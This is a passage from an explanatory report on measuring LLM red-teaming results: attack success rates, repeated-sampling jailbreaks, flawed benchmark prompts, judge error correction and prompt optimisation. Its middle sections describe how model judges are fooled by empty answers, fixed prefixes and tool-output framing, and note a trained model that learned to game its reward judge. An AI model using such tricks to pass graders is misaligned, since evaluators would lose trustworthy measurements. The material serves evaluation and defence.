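After nine attempts, 10% of the goals remain unreached, and after 99 attempts, 1% remain. If every goal instead had a 50% chance of being reached on each attempt, which gives the same one-shot attack success rate, only 0.2% would remain unreached after nine attempts.

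Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation against earlier data on 159 harmful requests. The failure rate on each individual request fell as quickly as the formula predicts, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models, but Llama 3 8B's average ASR rose faster than a power law. The attackers had jailbroken it on every request within their budget, so the test had no extremely difficult requests to slow the average down.

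This makes it possible to estimate the effect of a large number of attempts from a smaller number. Feng and colleagues assume that the goals' chances of success follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. They estimate b from the number of successes on each goal. If the ASR after n attempts is known, the prediction for a larger number N is

ASR after N attempts ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR after n attempts) × (n / N)^b

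With 100 attempts per goal, this method predicted the ASR after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The shop could also use this method by fitting a Beta distribution to its ASRs of 5% for one conversation and 25% for ten, which gives a b of about 0.2. The formula then predicts an ASR of 1 − 0.75 × (10/100)^0.2, or about 53%, for 100 conversations per goal. If the shop assumed that all its goals were equally difficult, it would predict 99%.

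Such a forecast depends on assumptions that may fail outside the laboratory. It assumes that attempts are independent, but a real attacker learns from refusals, and a shop may block a customer after several suspicious conversations. The Beta distribution also implies that an attacker will eventually achieve every goal. If the payment software refuses any refund above $200 without staff approval, no number of conversations with the assistant alone will produce a $900 refund, and the formula will overestimate the attacker's chance of success. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted values are specific to the requests, attack, model and judge used, and may change if any of these does.

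### How reliably one attack works

Goals differ in difficulty, and attack texts differ in how likely they are to succeed. An ordinary attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show the second difference because the evaluator tries each text only once and records a success or a failure.

In *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 384 different attacks on an application that also ran on GPT-4o, then sent each attack 50 times unchanged, for a total of 19,200 runs. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked fairly often. The researchers call an attack's expected success rate its discoverability, because an attacker who tries each text only once will probably overlook one that works only occasionally.

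The average of these 384 rates estimates the same quantity as the ordinary one-shot ASR, so only the spread of the rates adds new information. Suppose the shop's red team has ten attack texts and a one-shot ASR of 10%. In one case, each text works 10% of the time. A customer who tries all ten has a 65% chance of at least one refund, but if he posts the successful text online, it will fail for nine out of ten people who copy it. In the other case, one text always works and the others never do. A customer who tries all ten is certain to get a refund, and if he posts the successful text, it will work for everyone who copies it.

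The spread also affects how the shop should check a repair. The team might find an attack that works, change the system prompt and send the attack again. If the attack originally had only a 10% chance of success, it will probably fail the second time even if the change did nothing. It would have to fail 29 times in a row before the team could rule out a 10% success rate at the usual 5% level. Even if an attack fails in all 50 repetitions, the number used in the GPT-4o experiment, its true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

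Freenor and colleagues found further evidence that single attempts are noisy. They gave a language model pairs of similar attacks, one more successful than the other, and asked it to improve the instructions for writing attacks. The instructions improved more when they chose the pairs by success rates over 50 runs than when they used a single success and a single failure. The experiment used one model as attacker, target and judge, so it's unclear how far the result extends to other systems.

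### Harmful prompts that aren't harmful

Comparing two attack success rates can mislead, even when the tests use the same counting rule and number of attempts, if the prompts don't represent the intended goals. Chu and colleagues collected 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 kinds of violation. But models answered many of them without any jailbreak, with success rates ranging from 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% for Vicuna, and above 80% in some categories.

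Chouldechova and colleagues read the prompts and found a simpler explanation than the models being very unsafe. Some of the prompts do not seem to call for an answer that would break any policy. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how paid subscriptions to adult websites work.

They compared the ten prompts about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force when Chu and colleagues did their study. Complying with one prompt would clearly have violated the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. Many of the prompts began with "Can you" and asked for campaign material without naming a candidate or an issue, so a model could reasonably take them as questions about its abilities. In three cases, Llama 3 replied by asking for more details. Given these prompts, success rates above 80% don't support Chu and colleagues'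 conclusion that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this category.

The same problem casts some doubt on the 0.83 success rate for repeated sampling, because it comes from the same 160 requests. Some of those successes must be answers that the model had no reason to withhold. The 50 requests that Nguyen and colleagues used are more clearly harmful, so the rise in their success rate from 0% to 50% is better evidence that repetition alone can overcome a refusal.

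A comparison can be unfair even when both models get the same prompts, if those prompts are flawed. A model that answers a harmless question about how website subscriptions work gets a worse safety score than one that refuses, so the test rewards over-refusal. The shop's test would also reward over-refusal if its attack goals included refunds that the policy allows.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between categories of goals. If attacks succeed on 45% of the shop's refund goals and none of its address goals, the assistant may protect addresses better, or the red team's refund and address goals may differ in difficulty. Nobody has a scale for making an address request and a refund request equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. Comparing the rates does make sense if the goals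 in each category reflect what people ask for, because the rates then show which kind of failure occurs more often in practice.

A valid comparison sometimes requires different test procedures. If a developer has trained a new version of its model on the test prompts, reusing those prompts will make that version look safer than it is. A test of abusive language in Canada needs different prompts in English and French, but the results can still be comparable if both versions use the same definition of abuse. Using the same judge for two models can also create a difference where none exists, if the judge makes more mistakes on one model's answers than on the other's.

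### What to report with a success rate

Before the shop could use the rival assistant's 8%, it would need several details from the company selling that assistant, starting with what counted as a successful attack. Promising a forbidden refund and paying it are different failures, and a test that counts promises will give a higher rate than one that counts only payments. The shop would also need the list of goals, or at least how the company chose them and which rules they cover.

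Test conditions can also completely change a model's attack success rate. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, a prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface and used extended thinking, the injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt, and the rate had reached 78.6% by the 200th. Additional safeguards lowered that last figure to 57.1%.

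Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating how successes were counted: whether the percentage refers to answers or goals, how many answers the attack could use, when it stopped, and how the researchers selected an answer if there were several. They also recommend a separate account of the computation used, including by helper models. A plot of success rate against number of attempts covers much of this and lets readers find the rate for the number of attempts they expect an attacker to make.

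A matched baseline shows how much the attack contributed. If the red team makes ten attempts at each goal, it should also make the plain request ten times with the same settings. Suppose the shop's plain requests achieve 8 of the 40 goals and the attacks achieve 10. The attacks would then have raised the total by only two, and the shop would do better to work on the assistant's ordinary refusals than on defences against clever wording.

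A red team's records of individual attempts also help with comparisons, because they can show whether two attacks reached the same goals, which an average can't. Measuring how much the result varies from run to run requires repeating the whole test. Missing records are often impossible to reconstruct. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often defined their success rates ambiguously and left the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough for a recount.

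The shop could write an adequate report in a few lines. In November 2026, twelve people and a rewording program attacked a test copy of the assistant, with its usual system prompt and settings, through the customer chat window. They pursued 40 listed goals, with ten conversations per goal and up to eight messages per conversation. The payment system recorded a forbidden refund in 5% of the conversations and for 25% of the goals. Plain requests with the same limits achieved 20% of the goals. If the rival's maker can't provide the equivalent details for its 8% figure, the shop can test the rival assistant on the same 40 goals.

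## Can the judge that scores the answers be wrong or fooled?

The shop got its 5% from the payment system, which recorded any forbidden refund. Most red teams have no such record. If the forbidden result is a dangerous explanation or an abusive message, a person or a program has to read the answer and decide whether it counts. Suppose the rival assistant's maker got its 8% by having a language model read the transcripts. The model may have counted some harmless conversations and missed others in which the assistant gave in.

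### Kinds of judge

The simplest judge is a keyword rule, a program that searches each answer for typical refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. Because it checks only the wording, it wrongly counts a refusal in unusual words as a successful attack, and it misses attacks where the assistant apologises to the customer but then pays.

A trained classifier, like those companies use to block harmful messages, learns from labelled examples to sort answers into safe and unsafe. It can do badly on answers unlike those examples, and attacks often produce such answers.

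A model judge is a general-purpose language model given written grading instructions, called a rubric. A red team can change the grading standard by rewriting the rubric, without retraining the model. But the judge's prompt also includes the answer being graded, so text in the answer can influence the verdict.

Researchers check all automated judges against labels from human judges. But human judges disagree about contested harms, as red-teaming practitioners did about cannabis and song lyrics. Their labels also depend on the criteria they are given. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. A team that counted only usable instructions as harmful would have labelled some of the same answers harmless.

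### How errors change the success rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that a judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. If a is the true success rate, the estimand that an ASR is meant to capture, then with one attempt per goal

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term covers the real successes that the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms.

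Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two equally safe systems look different. Attacks succeed half the time on both systems, and the judge scores about 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge's TPR is 76% and its FPR is 16%, so the measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On the second, its TPR is 90% and its FPR is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. A buyer would choose the first system because it looks safer, and the judge's overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake.

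Judges err differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Errors can also vary with the attack. Some attacks add strings of gibberish to the request, which may lead the model to invent content that looks harmful but isn't, and common judges sometimes count this content as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a judge's error rates separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack.

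False alarms matter most when real successes are rare. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The measured success rate will be 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99, or about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. About 85% of the answers counted as successes will be harmless. Catching every real success would hardly change the measured rate, but halving the FPR would lower it to 3.4%. Success rates against the strongest current models are in this range. Gray Swan's tracker lists a rate of 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical misuse. If the judge behind a figure like that had an FPR of 1%, most of the successes it counted would be false alarms.

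Repeated attempts make this worse, because a goal counts as reached after one false alarm. Suppose the shop's assistant never broke the policy, but a judge with an FPR of 5% scored ten conversations per goal. If its errors were independent, it would wrongly count 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% of the goals as reached.

An attack that makes thousands of attempts can therefore look strong simply because the judge has thousands of chances to err. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested Best-of-N, the attack that relies on small random changes, with up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested. But it came last after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of counted successes that people confirmed.

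### Correcting for known error rates

If a red team knows its judge's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true success rate:

a = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two systems above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60, both 50%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 method for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this formula for model judges, with a confidence interval because the error rates are estimated from a calibration set, a sample of answers that people have also labelled.

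When successes are rare, even a fairly large calibration set may not be enough. Suppose people label 200 harmless answers and the judge wrongly counts ten of them as successful attacks. The estimated false positive rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. If the measured attack success rate is 5.9%, a false positive rate of 3% implies a true success rate of about 3%, while a false positive rate of 6% or more gives an estimate below zero. The red team would have no good evidence that any attack had worked, because the judge's errors could plausibly account for all the measured successes.

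*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the judge is poor. With a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 50%, the formula divides by the difference between them, 0.1, so a one-percentage-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

A more troublesome assumption is that the judge's error rates are the same in the calibration set as in the full test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to GPT-5.4, which had labeled 65,704 pairs from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a TPR of 87.1% and an FPR of 3.2%. The paper's confidence intervals allow for chance in those rates, but the paper acknowledges that the method assumes the rates hold for all 65,704 pairs.

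A team that calibrates its judge on one model and reuses the error rates for another assumes that the judge errs equally often on both. Red-teaming often violates this assumption, because new attacks and new models produce new kinds of answers. If the shop wants to compare its assistant with the rival, people should label a sample of answers from each.

### The same answers under different judges

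*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much test results depend on the choice of judge. The study used Garak, a popular open-source program that sends prepared attacks to a model and reports a success rate for each category. About 82% of Garak's built-in judges are rules, such as keyword searches. The researchers collected about 23,000 answers from three models and had Grok 4.1 judge them again with a general rubric.

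Since the attacks and answers stayed the same, any change in the results came from the judge. Garak's judges and Grok disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half of the answers in six categories. They disagreed on 1.3% of the answers in one category and 97% in the category that tests whether a model goes along with misleading claims.

To estimate which judge was right, the researchers had GPT-5.2 label the answers in the 22 disputed categories. Grok matched its labels 89% of the time and Garak's judges 72%, though Garak's judges did better in four categories. In the category with 97% disagreement, Garak's judge matched GPT-5.2 only 2% of the time. A judge that guessed would match far more often, so the two were probably using different definitions of success.

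The reference judge, GPT-5.2, is itself a model, so the 72% and 89% measure agreement with it and only approximate accuracy. GPT-5.2 agreed with one person, the paper's first author, on 93% of 200 answers. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the answer as a success and the author didn't. Some of Grok's advantage could come from Grok and GPT-5.2, both language models, making the same mistakes. The disagreement between Garak and Grok is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which was right.

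The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. That figure is the share of answers on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed, not an observed change in the success rate. The rate would move that far only if all the disagreements went in the same direction, and usually some cancel out.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four trained judges with human labels, using answers from five attacks on four open-weight models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were right only slightly more than half the time. Accuracy also varied with the model that wrote the answers. One classifier correctly labeled 45% of a small Llama model's answers to plain harmful requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

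The paper's title makes these judges sound worse than they are. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already counted as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. A judge could do no better than chance on this sample and still be right about most answers in an ordinary test. But every success in a reported success rate is an answer that some judge counted as harmful, so the finding is still a reason to doubt those rates.

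### Fooling a judge on purpose

The most direct way to test whether a judge's scores can be trusted is to submit an answer that deserves no credit. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested three benchmarks that use model judges by submitting a "null model", which gave the same irrelevant answer to every question. It achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which would have put it among the top models of the time. The result shows that a high score alone was no proof of a good model. It doesn't show that the scores of honest submissions were wrong, because the researchers had designed the null model's answer to fool the judges.

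A judge can be fooled without anyone intending it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this while training a model with rewards from a judge that compared the model's answers with reference solutions. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had learned to write only a generic phrase that introduces a solution, and the judge kept rewarding it.

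Zhao and colleagues then tried ten empty answers, including single punctuation marks, on a range of judges and five sets of questions. On one set of factual and common-sense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted the most effective empty answer as correct 80% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-4o, 4% for Claude 4 and 3% for OpenAI's o1. Each judge was given the correct answer, which should have made the task easy.

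Larger judges were often easier to fool. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such attacks, describes a possible reason, which is that larger models are more likely to solve the question themselves instead of grading the answer. Zhao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since leaving the question out of the judge's prompt made the empty answers much less effective.

Safety judges have similar weaknesses. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful answers and 300 refusals and added a short fixed text before or after each one. They tested nine of these texts on eight judges. Because the answers themselves stayed the same, if a judge had been right about the original and then changed its verdict, the added text had caused a new error.

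| Judge | Largest share of correct "unsafe" verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o mini, general rubric | 19.9% |
| Llama Guard 4, a classifier for filtering | 12.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, rubric limited to content | 1.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, general rubric | 0.4% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, a classifier for filtering | 0.3% |

A token refusal placed before the harmful answer fooled GPT-4o mini most often. Llama Guard 4 was most vulnerable to a false claim that the material was for a university course. Adding one sentence made a simple keyword judge count as harmful every refusal it had previously judged correctly. Two people checked a sample of the results and confirmed that 90 of 100 changed verdicts were errors. In the other ten, the original benchmark had labelled an answer as a refusal even though it contained usable harmful content.

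Texts that only changed the tone, such as a disclaimer, had much smaller effects, at most 4.8% for any model judge. None of the judges was a leading model, and the harmful answers came from models now several generations old. Still, the two filtering classifiers show how much judges can differ. A red team that used Llama Guard 4 could report a lower success rate for an attack just because the attack made models claim an educational purpose.

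Attackers can also automate the search for such weaknesses. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) introduces a program that learns which stylistic changes a particular judge favours and uses them to raise scores on several benchmarks. The paper warns that this threatens leaderboards and the data that companies use to train models.

### Panels of judges

One possible safeguard is to have several judges vote. *AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) used three models to judge whether rewritten prompts had made a small Llama model fail at tasks involving reasoning, following instructions and using tools, with a fourth model deciding split votes. Each pair of judges agreed 80–87% of the time, but nearly all the verdicts were "fail", and judges that almost always give the same verdict will agree often even if their verdicts don't depend on the evidence.

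Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement statistic κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For one pair of judges, the observed agreement was 86.7% and the chance agreement 87.3%, so κ was about −0.05. The judges may not have been guessing, because so few "pass" verdicts left little opportunity to show real agreement. The split votes are more informative. The panel split on five of 15 instruction-following tasks, two of 15 tool-use tasks and none of the reasoning tasks. With only 45 starting prompts and no independent check of the correct answers, the study can show where judges disagree but not how often they are right.

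Taking a vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. In *When Scanners Lie*, three model judges voting together matched the reference labels 88.1% of the time, slightly less than the 89.3% for Grok alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which its judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. Asking the same judge several times is even less effective. When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o mini, the share of changed verdicts fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. A split vote is still a good reason to have a person read the answer.

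### Checklists for usable harm

A judge may also err because its instructions don't define how much harmful detail counts as a success. In *AMT-X*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) had a jury of three models apply a checklist. Its critical items were whether the harmful answer was complete, whether it contained real values instead of placeholders, and whether it was detailed enough for someone to follow. They attacked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, with seven harmful goals each, and repeated the whole test three times.

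The attacks succeeded 97.6–100% of the time when an answer had to pass only one of the three critical items, but 66.7–78.6% of the time when it had to pass all three. Both rates came from the same answers, so up to a third of the attacks counted as successes without producing complete, usable instructions. The stricter rate is more relevant to someone worried about what an attacker could do with the answer, while the looser one may matter more to a company that wants its model to give no help at all.

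A checklist clarifies what the jury should look for but doesn't ensure that it judges each item correctly. In a trial with 34 human-labelled answers, the jury flagged 19 of the 20 harmful answers but also five of the 14 harmless ones, a false positive rate of about 36%. With these error rates, the correction formula turns a measured rate of 97.6% into 104%, which is impossible. Either 34 answers were too few to estimate the jury's error rates, or the jury behaved differently in the main test. The attacking program also received the jury's scores during each conversation, so it could learn which answers the jury scored highly as well as what made the model comply. Shen and colleagues recommend that people check some of the results.

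Better evidence supports telling a judge to ignore style. Zhou and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with two rubrics. The token refusal changed 19.9% of its correct verdicts under the longer rubric, even though that rubric already classed a refusal followed by harmful details as unsafe. It changed only 1.7% under a shorter rubric with instructions to ignore tone and framing and grade only usable harmful content.

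### Separating the answer from the instructions

A judge might be harder to fool if it could clearly distinguish its instructions from the answer it grades. Gros and Gleave (2026) tested this idea for FAR.AI in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* by presenting the answer as if a software tool had returned it. They chose this format because developers such as OpenAI train models to give tool output no authority. An automated attacker then searched for texts that would earn a good grade without answering the question, across seven judge models and three grading tasks.

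The separation mostly failed. In 60 comparisons with ordinary prompts, it made the judge easier to fool in 29 and harder to fool in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. When GPT-5.4 graded maths answers, attacks succeeded 28% of the time when the instructions and the answer were in one user message, and 60% of the time when the answer appeared as tool output. Gros and Gleave suspect that models learn to rely on tool output because search results and calculations are usually reliable in training. A judge may then be more likely to accept an answer that falsely claims to have passed a check if it comes from a tool.

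A plain warning in the system prompt sometimes worked better. When the answer was in the user's message, telling GPT-5.4 not to trust it cut the attack success rate on the maths task to 2%. But the same kind of warning didn't help when the answer came as tool output, where attacks still succeeded 63% of the time. Across all models and tasks, warnings clearly helped in seven of 42 comparisons and made things worse in three.

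The program that reads the judge's verdict can also be a weak point. In one task, it took the first score in the judge's reply, so an attack could succeed by getting the judge to repeat a perfect score, even if the judge then gave a low one. Reading the last score instead greatly reduced some attack success rates, although presenting the answer as tool output still often made attacks easier.

These results apply to the models' default settings and to attacks that used one fixed text for every question. In a small follow-up, GPT-5.4 mini was much harder to fool when it reasoned before grading. Zhao and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning was not a reliable defence in their tests, but retraining worked better. After they added 20,000 examples of empty answers to a judge's training data, its false positive rate on the ten empty answers fell to nearly zero, and it still agreed closely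 with people on ordinary answers. Retraining may not protect it against other kinds of deception.

### Checking a sample by hand

People can't read every answer in a large test, but they can read enough to estimate how often the judge is wrong. They need to read some of the answers the judge didn't count as successes, as well as some that it did. Multiplying a success rate by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does, removes false alarms but leaves out the successes the judge missed. In FAR.AI's check of its leaderboard judge, those came to about 24%.

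Suppose the shop also wants to know how often its assistant promises a forbidden refund without paying it. The payment system doesn't record these promises, so a model judge reads the 400 attack conversations and flags 40 of them, or 10%. Staff read those 40 and find that 18 contain such a promise. They then read 100 of the other 360, chosen at random, and find two more, which suggests about seven in all 360. The estimate is 25 of the 400 conversations, or about 6%.

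Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations nobody read. Staff found two promises in a sample of 100, so the full 360 could contain anywhere from those two to about 25, and the true rate could be between roughly 5% and 11%. Reading more of the unflagged conversations would narrow this range. The method works even if the judge's error rates differ from those in an earlier test, because staff check conversations from this one. If the shop does the same for the rival assistant, staff shouldn't know which assistant they are reading, or they may be more forgiving of their own.

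## Which diagnostic signals guide the rewriting of a prompt?

A hand check might show that the shop's assistant promises a forbidden refund in about 6% of attack conversations, but that figure doesn't show which sentence of the system prompt to change. The simplest diagnostic signal that helps with this is a list of failures sorted by cause. Suppose staff review the 16 ordinary requests that the assistant got wrong in the original test of 200. In nine, it counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. Staff add a sentence to the system prompt saying that the period starts on delivery, and run the test again.

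*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) describes this loop as define, test, diagnose and fix. Staff have to rerun all 200 requests, not just the nine, because the new sentence could make correct decisions wrong. If the score rises to 96%, the score on future customers' requests will probably be lower, since staff wrote the sentence after studying these errors. Developers therefore often split their examples into three groups. They use training examples to find faults, validation examples to choose between versions of the prompt, and test examples only at the end.

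In practice, developers often judge prompts more informally. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, interviewed five people who build applications on language models. On one team, three developers tried about 100 queries over an hour or two and settled on the system prompt if the results looked good. Another interviewee could arrange a proper human review only about once a month.

### Search and written criticism

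A program can also run the loop. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced APE, an early prompt optimiser. A language model proposes many instructions for a task, and the program scores them and keeps the best. APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one collection and 17 of 21 in another. The only signal APE needs is the score, so it can find a better prompt without anyone learning what was wrong with the old one.

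*Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) added a diagnostic step, in which a language model criticises the current prompt based on its errors and then edits it. The method, ProTeGi, makes several new versions of each prompt, keeps the best few and repeats. The criticism is called a "textual gradient", by analogy with the gradient in ordinary machine learning, which shows how to change each of a model's parameters to reduce its error. TextGrad (2024) extended the analogy by passing criticism back through systems made of several connected parts, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) revises each section of a prompt separately, because criticism of the whole prompt makes it hard to tell which part caused a failure.

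Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give the optimiser more to read. GEPA works in four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training examples.
2. It collects the model's reasoning and actions, along with any messages from the scoring software, such as the error that explains why a piece of code got zero.
3. A language model reads all this, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
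4. If the new prompt does better on the same examples, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA chooses which prompt to build on from those that do best on at least one validation example, leaving out any that another prompt makes redundant and favouring those that lead on many. If one version of the shop's prompt handled late returns best and another handled damaged parcels best, GEPA could develop both, whichever had the better average. In a comparison on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this method raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always building on the current best prompt raised it by 6.1.

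Over six tasks, GEPA raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad reached 59.1. If the score is reversed, the same optimiser searches for prompts that make a model fail. GEPA uses most of its runs for validation, so *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026) builds its pool of candidate prompts with checks that take less compute and runs full validation only once the pool is complete.

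### How much the diagnosis contributes

An optimiser that writes criticism also tries many prompts and keeps the good ones, so its gains could come from testing many prompts rather than from the criticism. *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026) tested this by comparing one such optimiser, GEPA, with a simpler method much like APE. The simpler method repeatedly shows a model some random examples, asks it for a prompt and keeps the best one. On GPT-4.1 mini, both methods averaged 61.1 over the same six tasks, and the simpler one needed 55% fewer runs.

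The two methods had equal averages but differed by task. GEPA was 6 points ahead on questions that require facts from several documents and almost 5 ahead on a mathematics test, while the simple method led on checking claims and protecting private information. These were single runs, so the smaller gaps may be chance. Reading the failures may help most when a system works in several steps, any of which could have gone wrong, but the comparison didn't test that part of GEPA separately.

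Incorrect criticism can also raise the score. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) deliberately gave optimisers wrong answers to the training questions. If criticism worked like a gradient, the resulting prompts should have been much worse. On three sets of questions with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found no significant loss of accuracy, though they could have missed a small loss, but probably not a large one. They attribute this to optimisers mostly improving general habits, such as reasoning step by step, and learning little from any particular question.

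One of their prompts did very well on puzzles about who is lying, even though it included a false rule that these puzzles always have a definite answer. The correct answer is occasionally "unknown". The rule arose after a model judge wrongly judged that one such puzzle had a definite solution, and it raised accuracy because the model had been answering "unknown" far too often. The shop could make the same mistake. If its assistant referred too many requests to staff, a rule that no request ever needs approval would raise its score on ordinary requests, but the assistant would then mishandle a request for $900, which does need approval.

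One remedy is to base the criticism on facts outside the model. *HERO* (2026) optimises prompts for code generation using the results of running the generated programs. It includes successes as well as failures, so that the optimiser has evidence of what to preserve.

### Prompts that fit the examples too well

Choosing the best of many prompts inflates its score, just as choosing the best attack setting does. Suppose the shop compares 20 prompts on 50 requests, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 92%. If their errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one will score 98% or more. Chen found much larger gaps between validation and test scores in practice. One prompt for GPT-4.1 mini scored 96.7% on the validation examples for an instruction-following task and 51.5% on the test. On the mathematics task, a longer search raised validation accuracy but lowered test accuracy.

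A prompt that keeps growing as it is rewritten can be a sign that it will do poorly on new examples. In *SAGE* (2026), an optimiser that investigates errors before editing kept adding rules to a prompt for one task until it reached about 12,000 tokens, and the prompt did poorly on new examples. On another task, where the diagnosis identified a specific fix, the same optimiser produced shorter prompts than competing optimisers. An optimiser in *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) recorded in its notes that rules about the subject matter helped on training examples but hurt on validation examples, and it spent the rest of the run removing them. Its final choice scored 52.0% on the test, against 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score, a difference of only four answers on 150 examples.

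### Four measurements of a prompt

In *Knowing How to Edit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for signals that would show what to change in the prompt for each question. They produced 11,530 prompts for questions from tests of reasoning, science and law, using standard templates, prompts written by a model in six styles, and recombinations of these. They ran each prompt ten times on Llama 3 8B and counted it as successful if more than half of the answers were right. Of eight measurements, they kept the four that best predicted success, which did not include a model's ratings of how clear, coherent and specific a prompt was.

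One of the four is the likelihood of the correct answer. If q is the question, p is the prompt and the correct answer consists of the tokens y_1 to y_T, the negative log-likelihood is

NLL = −(1/T) × Σ log P(y_t | q, p, earlier tokens of the answer)

Lower values are better. Chen and colleagues link high values to conflicting instructions, long preambles, inconsistent examples and a style of reasoning that doesn't suit the task. If the shop's system prompt includes instructions both to satisfy every customer and to refuse late returns, staff should state which rule takes priority.

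Stability measures how similar the answers are when the model runs the same prompt N times. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares every pair:

stability = 1 − (2 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ d_ij

Here d_ij is one minus the cosine similarity of answers i and j, and the sum covers each pair once. When stability is low, possible fixes are to give the answer a fixed format, limit the length of the reasoning, remove requests for creativity or add a short example. The shop could require every reply to end with "approve", "refuse" or "refer to staff".

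The other two signals use entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread. If each answer a has probability P(a), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ P(a) log₂ P(a)

Entropy is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 bit if it splits evenly between two answers. Query entropy, H(A | q), is the entropy of the answers when the model gets the question without any instructions. A high value suggests the question is ambiguous or lacks context, so the fix is to edit the question rather than the system prompt. For example, the shop's software could add the delivery date to the customer's message.

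Mutual information measures how much the instructions narrow the answers down:

MI = H(A | q) − H(A | q, p)

If the mutual information is low, the instructions hardly affect the answer, as with "answer carefully". The remedy is to replace such phrases with definitions, conditions and checks. The name "mutual information" is somewhat loose, since true mutual information is an average that can't be negative, whereas the difference measured here is negative if a prompt makes the answers more varied.

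### Consistent answers can be wrong

Suppose a customer wants to return an unused kettle after 20 days, which the policy allows. Without instructions, the assistant approves the refund half the time and refuses it half the time, so the query entropy is 1 bit. With the system prompt, it gives one of these answers 90% of the time, and the entropy falls to

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

The gain is 0.53 bits whether the assistant now approves the refund 90% of the time or refuses it 90% of the time.

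| Signal | Correct answer 90% of the time | Wrong answer 90% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Query entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
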